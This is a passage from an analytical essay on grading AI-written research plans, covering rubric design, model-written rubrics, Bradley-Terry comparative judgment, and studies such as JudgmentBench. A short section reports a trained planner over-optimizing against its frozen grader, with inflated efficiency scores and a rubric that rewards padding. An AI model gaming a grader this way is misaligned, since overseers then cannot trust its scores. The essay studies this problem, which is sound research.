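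An obvious remedy is to revise the criteria as outputs come in. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes a tool that lets people write criteria, grade outputs and revise. Nine practitioners who build software with language models tried it on a simple task, in which a model picked out well-known people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. Two, for example, first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to pass outputs in which most items were proper nouns. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said.

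The paper calls this criteria drift and describes it as a catch-22, because people need criteria in order to grade and need to grade in order to find their criteria. Revising the criteria helps, as it does when teachers update a marking scheme partway through a pile of assignments. But earlier outputs then need a second reading, and the final criteria depend on which outputs the grader happened to see. One participant gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades. The paper also suggests that more time probably would not make criteria settle, since people were adapting them to the outputs in front of them, but a study of nine people in sessions of at most 40 minutes can't establish that. Drift is likely to be worse for research reports, which are much less predictable than lists of names from tweets, but this study did not test it.

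A better objection to the worry about surprises is that most surprising ideas are bad. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with papers published by human researchers in the same areas. When experts reviewed proposals without knowing their origin, the AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst. A rubric that favours the expected may therefore be right more often than it is wrong, which is useful for sorting a large pile. But an average hides the rare surprising ideas that are good. Moreover, the reviewers judged proposals rather than results. The surprise in Report B came out of the experiment, and its proposal would have looked ordinary.

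### What experts recognise but cannot list

Foresight would not be enough if experts can't write down some of what they look for. Sadler thinks this is true of certain qualities, and draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge, which people acquire through experience and share by working together rather than through written accounts. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about law, where experienced readers recognise strategic judgment or persuasive force but find them hard to list in advance. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, describes the same difficulty in medicine, law, education, finance and scientific research. In each field, someone has to turn experts' implicit standards into explicit criteria without losing the knowledge behind them.

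Some of this knowledge is unwritten but could be written down. Sharma and colleagues describe implicit requirements, such as that an explanation of a medical treatment should mention side effects, whether or not the reader asked about them. The person asking may not think to state this requirement, but an expert writing a rubric can. Nobody knows how much would remain unwritten after a determined effort to write such requirements down, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure it, since no one can count criteria that can't be stated.

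A standard that nobody can state may be no more than taste or prejudice, and the record of holistic grading gives some support to this concern. Sadler, who is sympathetic to holistic grading, lists faults that researchers have documented since the 1920s. Graders mark a middling work down when it follows several excellent ones, give better marks to students they like, show bias by race and gender, and grow more lenient or more severe as they go through a pile. Sadler adds that scoring by criteria is unlikely to avoid these faults, since each criterion requires a small judgment of the same kind.

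The same doubt affects expert verdicts on AI research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a study from July 2026, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote each paper then graded what the agents produced. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions themselves. People who have spent months on a problem can probably notice things that no rubric would include. But these graders also knew that an AI system had written the reports, and they might prefer the approach they took themselves, as the team acknowledges in its essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. A verdict alone doesn't show whether it came from the graders' knowledge of the problem or from bias.

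One way to test whether an expert's unexplained verdict is more than personal taste is to ask several experts who haven't discussed the work. If they agree but can't explain why, the verdict isn't one person's taste, although it could still be a shared prejudice. When later results are available, checking whether the verdicts predicted them would be a better test. Written criteria have the advantage that other people can read them and object. The case for tacit knowledge therefore supports collecting an expert's overall verdict alongside the rubric scores, but only weakly supports dropping the rubric.

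### Weights that a field has not agreed on

Experts who compare their verdicts often find that they value different things. Baig and colleagues traced about a fifth of the disagreements between their researchers to how each weighed importance, tractability and novelty.

Those weights can decide which proposal wins. Suppose one proposal scores 9 out of 10 for importance, 4 for tractability and 5 for novelty, and its rival scores 5, 9 and 5. With weights of 50, 30 and 20 percent, the first proposal wins by 6.7 to 6.2. If the weights for importance and tractability are swapped, it loses by 5.7 to 7.0. Two experts who chose these different weights could agree on every score and still rank the proposals in opposite orders. For student work, Sadler points out that no accepted principle, convention or evidence determines the weights. The same seems true of research, so a rubric's author has to choose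 the weights without an agreed basis for them.

In practice the weights may matter less than this example suggests. Gursahaney, Idrisov and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Thesis Assessment*, asked 84 university supervisors to divide 100 percent among the criteria for each part of a student thesis, 35 criteria in all. The supervisors' average weights differed from an AI grading system's default weights by 4.3 percentage points per criterion, and by 16 points at most. The system then graded 80 theses with each set of weights. With the default weights, its marks differed from the supervisors' marks by 11.18 percent on average. The best set of weights from the survey reduced this to 10.85 percent, which was not a statistically significant change. When two supervisors had marked the same thesis, their marks differed by only 4.44 percent.

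So the weights were not the system's main problem. But the experiment used averages over many supervisors, and averaging removes the disagreement at issue. Weights also make little difference when the same works do well on most criteria. This may well be true of theses, since a student who argues carefully has probably read carefully too. Importance and tractability, however, tend not to go together, because researchers solve the easy important problems first and those still open are often hard.

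Someone has to weigh these qualities even without a rubric. A funder who ranks proposals by overall impression also applies weights, and nobody else can see or dispute them. But when there are many funders and reviewers, a project that one of them rejects can find support from another. When a single rubric provides the reward for training a widely used model, one author's weights affect everything the model goes on to propose.

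### Making the question narrower

The best way to handle all four obstacles is to ask a narrower question. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark built on 15 open problems from ten scientists, does this by having experts specify the direction of a follow-up study and the conditions the resulting paper must meet.

Conditions of this kind are much easier to foresee than findings. Whatever a study of lie detection discovers, the numbers in the report should match the recorded outputs, and the method it describes should be the one the team used. Researchers who disagree about the project's importance can still agree on these conditions. When the research direction is fixed, nobody has to weigh the project against its rivals either. Sadler similarly exempts certain technical tasks from the critique. A preset list is adequate for a design task with clear performance criteria if all that matters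 about a solution is whether it works, how efficient it is and how well it handles difficult cases. Narrowing a research question makes it more like such a task.

Open research can therefore have a usable rubric, at least for checking that a study is complete and sound, but an expert still has to write the conditions for each new direction. The larger problem is that the expert has already chosen the direction, and a poor choice can make months of competent work worthless. In Ye and Benton's task, the model has to decide which experiment should come first and defend the choice. If an expert names the experiment beforehand, most of that task is already done, and a high score no longer shows that the model can tell a promising experiment from a pointless one.

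Narrowing also makes it hard for the rubric's author to decide how to treat results. If the conditions for the lie-detection study include a working detector, Report B fails, even though it is the better research. If they cover only how the team carried out and reported the work, both reports pass, because Report A also gives accurate numbers and describes its methods correctly. Conditions that every acceptable study must meet can identify a bad paper but can't rank the papers that pass.

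## Rubrics taken from papers or written by models

Experts can't write a rubric for every research question, so researchers have tried having models write them. A model can turn the work described in a published paper into criteria, or it can write criteria from the question alone. Rubrics taken from papers have worked well enough to train a model whose research plans experts prefer. Rubrics written from the question alone often miss the criteria that determine which answer is better, even though they usually look sensible.

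### Turning a paper into a rubric

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to write research plans, using rubrics that other models had extracted from papers. The user gives the model a goal with some constraints, and the model replies with a plan of up to 750 words. Because the user chooses the goal, the model doesn't have to judge what is worth studying.

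Llama 4 Maverick picks out up to three insights from each paper, by which Goel and colleagues mean new ways of solving a problem. For each insight, it writes a research goal describing the situation in which the researchers needed it, 15 criteria that a valid plan must meet, and a reference solution summarising what the paper did. It is told to leave out trivial details and unpredictable numerical results. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, cuts the 15 criteria to ten, checks the quality of all three parts and keeps the best goal from each paper. The process produced 6,872 training goals from machine-learning conference papers, and separate sets from medical papers and from preprints in eight quantitative subjects.

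During training, Qwen3-30B writes eight plans for the same goal. A frozen copy of the model from before training grades them, and only this grader sees the rubric and the reference solution. A model can therefore learn from a grader no more capable than itself, because checking a plan against a requirement is easier than thinking of the requirement.

The grader also applies seven general guidelines, which are the same for every goal. For each criterion, it finds the relevant part of the plan and checks that this part:

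- covers everything in the criterion
- gives specific details
- has no overlooked flaws
- justifies its choices
- avoids needless cost
- raises no ethical problems
- is consistent with the rest of the plan

A criterion counts as met only if the grader finds no violation. The reward is then:

reward = criteria met / total criteria − penalty

The penalty is 1 if the plan is too long or in the wrong format, and 0 otherwise. A plan that meets six of the ten criteria earns 0.6, or −0.4 if it runs over 750 words. Without the length limit, the model could raise its score just by writing longer plans, which touch on more criteria.

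Goel and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them one at a time, using a smaller planner, Qwen3-4B. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the resulting plans, which were for goals outside the training set.

| Training of the planner | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0% |
| Full method | 29.7% |
| General guidelines only | 20.9% |
| Criteria from the paper only | 19.8% |
| Full method, without filtering the training goals | 28.8% |
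| Imitation of the reference solutions | 3.4% |

The guidelines and the paper's criteria each produced about half of the gain on their own. This comparison favours the full method, because Claude graded every plan with the same combination of criteria and guidelines that the full method had trained on. But the full method also did better when model judges simply chose which of two plans they preferred, winning 63 percent of comparisons with the guidelines-only version and 69 percent with the criteria-only version. On feasibility, however, it won only 16 and 29 percent, respectively.

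Training the planner to imitate the summaries made it worse. It picked up their style but began to ignore requirements stated in the goal. The summaries, which served as the reference solutions, were also poor examples. Claude marked only 24.1 percent of the criteria as met in them, which Goel and colleagues attribute to Llama 4 Maverick leaving out important details.

In an earlier version of the method, taking the reference solution away from the grader lowered the trained planner's score only from 21.7 to 20.0 percent. The criteria worked nearly as well without an official answer, a condition Lin's examination study never tested. However, these criteria came from the same paper as the solution and may have contained much of it.

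### What experts thought of the plans

Goel and colleagues had experts judge the plans in one field, machine learning. Twenty-five experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, compared the trained and untrained models' plans for 100 goals. Three experts spent 45 minutes each on every goal (225 hours in total). The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70 percent of the comparisons. All three experts agreed on 33 of the goals, and they preferred the trained model's plan for 31 of them. Its plans scored 7.9 out of 10 on average, a clear but modest improvement over the untrained model's 7.3.

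The trained model won most comparisons on soundness (72.5 percent) and on meeting the goal's requirements (77.1 percent), but fewer than half on clarity (43.7 percent) and feasibility (36.4 percent). A rubric of ten required features rewards a plan for adding things but never for leaving them out. The guideline on cost should have counteracted this, but the frozen grader's marks for efficiency kept rising while a stronger judge's fell. The gap between the two graders' overall scores also began to widen after about 120 steps, a sign of over-optimization, and Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100.

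The experts also considered 84 percent of the criteria necessary for a good plan. This strongly supports extraction as a source of sensible criteria, but it doesn't show that the lists were complete. When the experts applied the criteria themselves, they marked 79.8 percent as met in the trained model's plans and 73.8 percent in the untrained model's, a difference of only six points.

The evidence from other fields is weaker because it comes only from model judges. Three leading models, grading with the extracted rubrics, found relative improvements of 12 to 22 percent. When they compared whole plans without a rubric, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the trained model's plans in 56 to 69 percent of comparisons on medical and preprint goals, but Claude Sonnet 4 chose them in only 29 percent. Claude's result is weak evidence, since its choices in machine learning had matched the experts' only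 half the time. But the majority vote of the three judges didn't match the experts' choices closely either (kappa 0.30).

Training on medical papers also improved plans for preprint goals, slightly more than training on preprints did. The model seems to have learned general habits, such as being specific and thorough, more than the requirements of one field. If so, the benefit should extend to unanswered questions, for which no rubric exists.

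### The limits of a single paper

A rubric taken from a paper tends to describe the method that the paper used. One goal that Goel and colleagues extracted is to improve the documentation of software tools so that language models can use them more reliably. The framework for doing this must run automatically and learn from the models' experience with the tools. About half of the ten criteria in its rubric restate such requirements. Others require a trial-and-error process, a way to diversify exploration, and a stopping rule that compares successive versions of the documentation.

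Those are features of a particular solution. A rival plan might correct the documentation from records of failed calls, with no exploration. It might use fewer resources and work just as well, but it would probably fail the criteria on trial and error and on diverse exploration. The goal has a similar bias, because the model that wrote it already had access to the insight the problem was supposed to call for. Researchers rarely start from a problem description shaped around the solution.

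*RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a single source leaves out, though in finance rather than science. The team sorted 3,079 Chinese financial research reports into 99 types, such as studies of how oil and gas producers operate, and listed the analytical questions that recur within each type. A single report typically covered only about 54 percent of the questions for its type. Scoring ten AI agents on only the questions that one report addressed, instead of the full set, raised their completeness scores by 10.5 points and changed their ranking. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.60, which is equivalent to reversing the order of nine of the 45 pairs of agents.

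*RubricAtlas* therefore builds each rubric from a whole collection of reports, with a median of 30 per type. For an oil and gas producer, one question is what gives the firm an advantage over its competitors and whether that advantage can last. A report has to name the advantage with figures that a reader can check, compare the firm with named competitors, and discuss what could sustain or erode its position. The rubric doesn't specify which advantage is the right one. The checks cover whether an analysis is present, but not whether it is correct. Two model judges agreed fairly consistently on these checks, with a kappa of 0.71. Their agreement with one of the researchers, a finance graduate student, was lower, at 0.49 and 0.43.

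Pooling sources can also help with grading plans for new research. A rubric extracted from a single paper is available only after the research is done, when nobody needs a plan for it. A rubric for a type of study can apply to a new case, such as a firm that no analyst has covered. In science, a team could write a rubric based on many published tests of lie detectors and use it to grade a plan for a new test. *RubricAtlas* didn't test anything of this kind.

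The drawback of pooling is that common practice becomes the standard. If most published tests of lie detectors have no condition in which the model is honestly mistaken, the pooled rubric may not require one. *RubricAtlas* partly counters this by giving double weight to questions that only a minority of reports address, but it drops most questions that appear in fewer than three reports.

### Rubrics written from the question alone

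A model can write criteria for a new question without any paper to draw on. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) compared such rubrics with human ones while keeping everything else the same. Its 1,147 tasks cover chat, coding, science and mathematics, instruction following and safety, but not research. Each task has a request and two responses, one of which people had judged better. Annotators wrote a short list of yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the responses. Seven models then judged which response was better, first with no rubric, then with a model-written one, and finally with the human one. The table shows results for four of the models.

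| Judge | No rubric | Model-written rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Some judges do worse than chance because many pairs are deliberately misleading, in that the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident. Model-written rubrics helped every judge, but six of the seven gained less than seven points. Human rubrics added another 22 to 28 points and brought every judge except GPT-4o-mini to between 82 and 86 percent.

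More computing didn't close the gap between model-written and human rubrics. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with 32 generated rubrics than with four. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4 percent with two randomly chosen human criteria per task, but only 58.0 percent with a complete model-written rubric.

The best of five methods for generating rubrics recovered 54 percent of the human criteria, and with every method more than half of the generated criteria matched no human one. One request asks for the savings on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the response to ask for the missing rate. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so a response that makes up a rate of 3 percent scores higher than one that asks for the rate. A similar failure in research would be serious, because a plan may rest on a false assumption in the question.

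The size of the gap probably doesn't carry over to ordinary tasks. Zhang and colleagues looked for hard cases, and one of their filters selected pairs on which model judges had reasoned badly. Models that misjudge a pair may well write poor criteria for it too.

Models apply rubrics badly, but the generated rubrics also worked less well than human ones when people applied them. In a smaller study, two people judged 100 of the pairs and chose the better response 92 percent of the time with the human rubrics and 61 percent with rubrics written by Gemini. Nobody measured how well they would have done without a rubric, so the generated rubrics may have misled them or may just not have helped much.

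Results for model-written rubrics were more favourable in a medical study, *PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026). Cancer doctors in specialist training wrote 3,130 criteria for 282 real questions that patients and their families had sent to a pancreatic cancer helpline. GPT-5 wrote a second set of rubrics from the same instructions and sample responses. The 22 models tested scored 17.9 points higher on average under GPT-5's rubrics than under the doctors', and the highest score reached 95.2 percent. However, 18 of the 22 models moved by at most one place in the ranking.

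A generated rubric can therefore be much too easy and still put models in nearly the right order. This is compatible with the poor results in *RubricBench*, because the two studies tested rubrics on different tasks. Zhao and colleagues ranked models that differed widely in ability, with scores between 46.5 and 82.3 percent under the doctors' rubrics, and averaged each model's score over 282 questions, which cancels out much of the error on single questions. In *RubricBench*, Zhang and colleagues needed the right verdict on each pair of responses to the same request.

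Reinforcement learning is closer to the harder case, because Goel and colleagues' method rewards a plan according to how it compares with seven others for the same goal, all from the same model. A generated rubric that reliably ranks 22 models may still be poor at identifying the best of those eight plans. It is also a poor basis for a pass mark because its scores are so high.

### Improving a rubric by testing it

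Models might write better criteria if they had good examples. In *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026), a model looks up similar questions and uses their human-written rubrics as a guide. On health questions, the rank correlation between responses' scores under the model's rubrics and under doctors' rubrics rose from 0.43 with no examples to 0.47 with random examples and 0.55 with similar ones. The model's rubrics also became more repetitive, and two criteria about the same quality count it twice.

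Dhole also tried the method on the report-writing requests in ResearchRubrics. A model rated how similar the generated criteria were to the human ones, and the score rose from 0.514 to 0.576. This is only weak evidence that the rubrics would grade reports better, because Dhole didn't grade any reports with them. On the health questions, one training method produced rubrics that were more similar to the doctors' than those written with no examples, but scores under those rubrics had a correlation of only 0.33 with scores under the doctors' rubrics, the lowest of any method. Looking up examples also requires existing expert rubrics for similar questions, which most areas of research don't have.

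*Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests each criterion on pairs of outputs before accepting it. The rubric starts empty, and a model proposes criteria one at a time. For example, it might propose that a plan for detecting lies must include a condition in which the model under study is honestly mistaken. A model writes a plan with this control, then a copy with the control removed, and a judge compares the two. This test alone would accept useless criteria, because removing part of a finished plan tends to damage it.

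In a further test, a model writes the best plan it can without the control, then edits the plan to add it. The criterion goes into the rubric only if the judge prefers the version with the control in both this test and the cutting test. A requirement that every plan have five stages might pass the cutting test, but it should fail when a model adds two pointless stages to a good three-stage plan.

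Yang, Pan and colleagues found that models identified the better of two rubrics more often when they compared responses written to fit the rubrics than when they compared the rubrics' text. Each pair consisted of an existing rubric and a copy with a plausible but harmful criterion added. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 38 percent of the time when it compared the text and 73 percent when it compared the responses. A second model improved from 34 to 65 percent.

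However, a planted bad criterion is easier to spot than a missing good one. The method also depends on the judge. A model that fails to recognize why the honestly mistaken condition matters may judge a plan no better for including it, and would then reject one of the most important criteria.

*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) looks for missing criteria by comparing several attempts at the same task. Its tasks involve spreadsheets, not research. In one example, a user asks for a column of totals. One attempt fills it with formulas and another pastes in the correct numbers, which won't update if the data change. A rubric that checks only the numbers gives both full marks. The difference between the attempts shows that a criterion is missing, and a model then writes one. In effect, this automates what people do when they revise their criteria after seeing new outputs.

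The resulting rubrics passed 29.5 percent of wrong spreadsheets, compared with 42.6 percent for rubrics that the same model wrote from the task and the original spreadsheet. Most of that improvement came from showing the model the correct answer, in the form of the differences between a finished reference spreadsheet and the original, rather than from comparing attempts. When Hasanbeig and colleagues repaired rubrics using a single attempt per task, the repairs made no difference to the grading.

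Attempts from three models were more useful, leading to repairs on 20 tasks where a single attempt had revealed no problem. AI reviewers examined 19 of these repairs and judged 11 to be improvements, four to be harmful and four to be neutral. They also found that the reference spreadsheet was wrong in 11 of the 19 tasks, so disagreement between the models and the reference often meant that the reference needed correcting. However, some of the harmful repairs made a rubric accept a mistake that all three models had made.

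The same thing could happen with research plans. If one of three plans for detecting lies includes the honestly mistaken condition, comparing the plans can reveal it, and the rubric can then require it. If all three plans leave it out, the comparison won't show that a criterion is missing.

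## Judging by comparison instead of by criteria

Comparative judgment lets a grader base a choice on a quality that no criterion mentions. Suppose a rubric for lie-detection plans has no criterion for distinguishing lies from honest mistakes. An expert comparing two plans may still notice that only one can do this, and choose it for that reason.

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone worked out the theory behind this method in 1927. When people judge which of two weights is heavier, a weight doesn't feel exactly the same every time, so they sometimes pick the lighter one, and they do this more often when the weights are close. How often people choose one thing over another therefore measures the distance between the two. This also works for qualities that no instrument can measure, such as how strongly a statement favours capital punishment.

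Examiners later applied the idea to student work by looking at two essays at a time and picking the better one. In adaptive versions, software uses the results so far to choose the next pair. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang and colleagues review this literature, including Pollitt (2012) and a 2019 meta-analysis by Verhavert and colleagues, and conclude that comparison is more reliable than rubric grading for complex work such as essays. Rubrics can also produce high agreement, because they narrow what graders look at.

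### Turning choices into scores

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. Each output has a score, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores, a and b:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a−b))

If the scores are equal, each output wins half the time. A lead of 1 point gives output A a 73 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 2 points gives it an 88 percent chance. A win rate of p corresponds to a lead of ln(p / (1 − p)).

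Suppose experts compare three research plans, giving 20 verdicts on each pair. Plan A beats B in 15 of the 20, a lead of ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10. B beats C in 12, a lead of ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41. Adding the two leads puts A ahead of C by about 1.50, so A should beat C 82 percent of the time. It wins 16 of 20, or 80 percent, so no set of scores fits all three results exactly. Fitting the model gives the scores at which each plan's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, which is 31 for A, 17 for B and 12 for C. With the average set to zero, the scores are 0.83 for A, −0.23 for B and −0.60 for C.

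| Pair | Actual wins | Difference in score | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 15 of 20 (75%) | 1.06 | 74% |
| A against C | 16 of 20 (80%) | 1.43 | 81% |
| B against C | 12 of 20 (60%) | 0.37 | 59% |

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged. Three excellent plans and three useless ones could therefore receive the same scores.

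The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that plans can be ranked on a single scale from worse to better. Suppose three experts rank the plans A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, because they weigh importance, tractability and novelty differently. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Bradley–Terry gives all three plans the same score, just as it would if nobody could tell them apart. Experts who compare plans don't have to agree on weights, but their disagreement still affects the result and becomes harder to see.

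### How many comparisons a ranking needs

The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of outputs. Three plans form 3 pairs, 20 plans form 190, and 100 plans form 4,950. Experts don't have to judge every pair, though. A judge who never made a mistake could sort 20 plans with 62 well-chosen comparisons, because many results follow from those already known. Bradley–Terry uses the same kind of inference when B's results against A and C help place A relative to C.

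Most of the judging effort goes toward compensating for wrong verdicts. In the example above, B beat C in 12 of 20 verdicts, but two equally good plans would split the votes at least that unevenly about half the time. The table shows how many independent verdicts a pair needs before the majority has a 95 percent chance of choosing the better output.

| Chance that one verdict is right | Verdicts needed per pair |
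|---|---|
| 90% | 3 |
| 75% | 9 |
| 67% | 23 |
| 55% | about 270 |

Adaptive methods save effort by concentrating on pairs with similar scores, where the result is hardest to predict and another verdict adds the most information. But experts are also most often wrong on these pairs, so fully ranking similar plans still takes many comparisons. Picking out the clearly weak plans takes far fewer.

These figures assume that the experts' errors are independent, and more verdicts don't correct a bias that the experts share.

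### Lawyers who graded the same work both ways

*JudgmentBench*, published in May 2026, is the most direct test so far of rubrics against comparison. Yang and colleagues took 30 tasks from a private collection made by the legal AI company Harvey, such as drafting a memo on employee shares in a merger or finding weaknesses in a motion. Legal experts had already written a rubric for each task, and other experts had reviewed it.

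Any test of two grading methods needs a standard of quality that doesn't depend on either one. The team made its own by having Claude Opus 4.6 write each document at three levels: excellent, good and intermediate. The prompt asked for the chosen level on all six of these qualities at once:

- depth of analysis
- precision
- completeness
- clarity of reasoning
- willingness to take a position
- handling of ambiguity

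The model wrote 50 versions at each level of each task, so the lawyers rarely saw the same documents.

The 51 lawyers had 3 to 35 years of experience, with a median of 10. For each task, a lawyer received one document from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs, with no ties allowed. The method alternated from task to task, and no lawyer graded the same task both ways. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

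| Measure | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgments that favour the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

For the single rubric judgments, the team checked which of two documents scored higher and counted a tie as half. The times don't include writing the rubrics, and including it would add to the advantage of comparison.

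The gap looks much larger in rank correlation (0.76) than in the accuracy of individual verdicts (13 percentage points) because the rank correlation pools many lawyers' verdicts before checking the order. Each pair of levels in each task received about 17 comparisons. If each verdict has a 66.9 percent chance of being right and the errors are independent, a majority of 17 is right 93 percent of the time. At 54.2 percent, the majority is right only about 64 percent of the time. The actual results were close to this. Pooled comparisons put 91 percent of the pairs of levels in the intended order, and average rubric scores put 57 percent in that order.

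The lawyers' errors seem to have been roughly independent. Two verdicts on the same pair of levels agreed 55.3 percent of the time, close to the 56 percent (0.669² + 0.331²) expected from independent verdicts that are each right 66.9 percent of the time. A high correlation is therefore compatible with weak individual judgments. As Yang and colleagues point out, recruiting more lawyers would push the correlation towards 1 even if none of them judged any better.

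Rank correlation is also a coarse measure with only three levels, because a task without ties can only score 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. If 25 of the 30 tasks came out in perfect order and the other five had two neighbouring levels swapped, the mean would be 0.917. The rubric's 0.150 is close to the zero expected from random ranking.

Which measure matters depends on the purpose. Because each lawyer saw different documents, the pooled result shows that comparison can rank three ways of prompting a model. That is useful to someone who can collect many verdicts and wants to know which of two AI systems writes better research plans. For someone choosing between two particular plans with only one expert to ask, the relevant figure is the 66.9 percent.

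### From legal documents to research

Length is the biggest problem with applying this study's findings to research. The excellent documents were typically twice as long as the intermediate ones, and always choosing the longer document would have matched the intended order in 99.3 percent of the comparisons. The lawyers matched it in 66.9 percent, so they clearly weren't just counting words, but length may still have influenced them.

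Yang and colleagues tested this by reversing which document was longer. If an excellent document had 1,500 words and its rival had 800, the model rewrote the rival at the same lower level with about 2,200 words, making it 700 words longer instead of 700 words shorter. Twelve of the lawyers returned to make 300 of these comparisons. They preferred the excellent document 43.7 percent of the time, down from 70.3 percent originally.

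A simple model separates the two influences. Let L be the advantage of being longer and Q the advantage of everything else:

win rate when longer = 50 + Q + L

win rate when shorter = 50 + Q − L

Half the difference between the two rates gives L = 13.3 points, which leaves Q = 7.0 points. About two thirds of the original advantage over chance was therefore associated with length, and with length balanced the excellent documents would win 57 percent of the time. The estimate is imprecise, since the share of the advantage not associated with length could be anywhere from 6 to 57 percent. L may also not be entirely bias, because a longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions, and the rewritten documents may really have been more useful than the originals.

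The 57 percent is not far above the rubrics' 54.2 percent, but rubric scores may also depend partly on length, and the team reports none for the rewritten documents. The experiment therefore weakens the case for comparison but doesn't show that comparison's advantage over rubrics disappears.

It is also unclear whether the excellent documents were actually better. Their ranking came from the instructions to the model, although a lawyer with more than 30 years of experience reviewed the approach and found it realistic. The seven graders with at least 20 years of legal practice were the least likely to favour the higher level, choosing it in 55.7 percent of comparisons, while the three least experienced lawyers chose it in 74.6 percent. These groups are too small to support much, but the pattern is worrying if experience is supposed to help people recognise quality.

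The results for model judges raise the same doubt. All eight followed the intended order more closely when they compared documents than when they used the rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the order in 89.0 percent of its comparisons, far more than the lawyers did. A judge that simply preferred longer documents would have scored even higher, so Claude's score may reflect document length as well as, or instead of, skill in judging legal work. Claude may also have recognised the kind of writing that a closely related model produces when asked for excellent work.

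When GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, its scores tended to reverse the intended order, with a mean correlation of −0.250. It gave the excellent documents more points for their content but also deducted more for errors and irrelevant material. Removing the deductions made its scores follow the intended order much better, but made little difference for the human graders. Yang and colleagues count the reversal as a failure of the rubric method, but if the longer documents really contained more errors, the deductions were correct and the intended order was wrong.

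The rubrics may have been poorly suited to the test. They had between 2 and 26 criteria, and two criteria can hardly distinguish three levels of quality. On about three quarters of the criteria, documents from different levels received the same points. The team examined five of the rubrics closely and found that most criteria corresponded to the six qualities, but mainly to completeness. A rubric with more criteria for depth or precision might have done better. The study shows that these rubrics were bad at detecting these differences, but it doesn't establish that rubrics in general are bad at detecting quality.

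In the main experiment all six qualities rose and fell together, but a real research plan may ask an important question and propose a poor method for answering it. The team therefore had GPT-5.4 judge 1,500 pairs of plans with mixed qualities. Comparison led by a similar margin, matching the intended order 58 percent of the time against 45 percent for rubrics. No lawyers judged the mixed pairs, so the result doesn't show how experts would handle the trade-offs.

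A lawyer can check a memo against the contract it describes, but an expert who prefers one experiment to another is partly predicting what the experiments will find. Goel and colleagues' study is closer to this case, because its machine-learning experts judged research plans both by comparison and by rubric. They usually preferred the trained model's plan to the untrained model's, although they gave the two similar rubric scores. Experts comparing whole plans may notice differences that the criteria miss, but a small, consistent lead in rubric score could also explain their preference.

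The evidence reasonably supports using pooled comparisons to rank AI systems that write research plans. The support for trusting a single comparison between two plans is much weaker, especially if the comparison was quick.

### The effects of order and length

Judges can also favour an output because of where it appears. A model that reads two plans in one prompt may tend to choose the first or the second whatever they contain, and Baig and colleagues measured this tendency in judges of safety proposals. The Bradley–Terry formula can include it as a bonus, h, for the plan that comes first:

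P(A wins when shown first) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a−b+h))

Suppose A is slightly better, with a lead of 0.4, and appearing first adds 0.8. The judge then chooses A 77 percent of the time when A comes first and 40 percent when it comes second. Anyone who always showed A second would conclude that B was better.

The remedy is to ask the judge twice, with the positions swapped. A's two win rates average 58 percent, close to the 60 percent it would get from a judge with no order effect. In a large set of comparisons, randomising the order is enough, because the bonus then helps each plan about equally often. For a single pair, experimenters often accept a winner only if it wins in both positions and call everything else a tie. If the two verdicts are independent, the judge in this example picks A both times in 31 percent of trials, picks B both times in 14 percent, and gives conflicting verdicts in the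 other 55 percent.

Judging each pair again with the order swapped doubles the number of judgments. It removes the bias toward one position but doesn't make the judge any better at recognizing the stronger plan. A judge that always picks the first plan, for example, will produce only ties. Still, a high rate of contradictions between the two orders is a useful warning, and experimenters can measure it without knowing which plan is better.

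Length is harder to deal with because an output is the same length wherever it appears. As a precaution, Yang and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to ignore length when they used it to check that their quality levels were distinguishable. It still preferred the longer levels about two thirds of the time. It should have preferred them if they were better, so the result doesn't show whether the instruction worked.

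Another precaution is to give all outputs the same word limit, as Goel and colleagues did during training. This is practical for research plans, but it removes the advantage of an author who needs the extra space for something important. Reversing the lengths, as in the experiment with the lawyers, better shows how much length matters. However, it requires rewriting each output, which can change more than the length.

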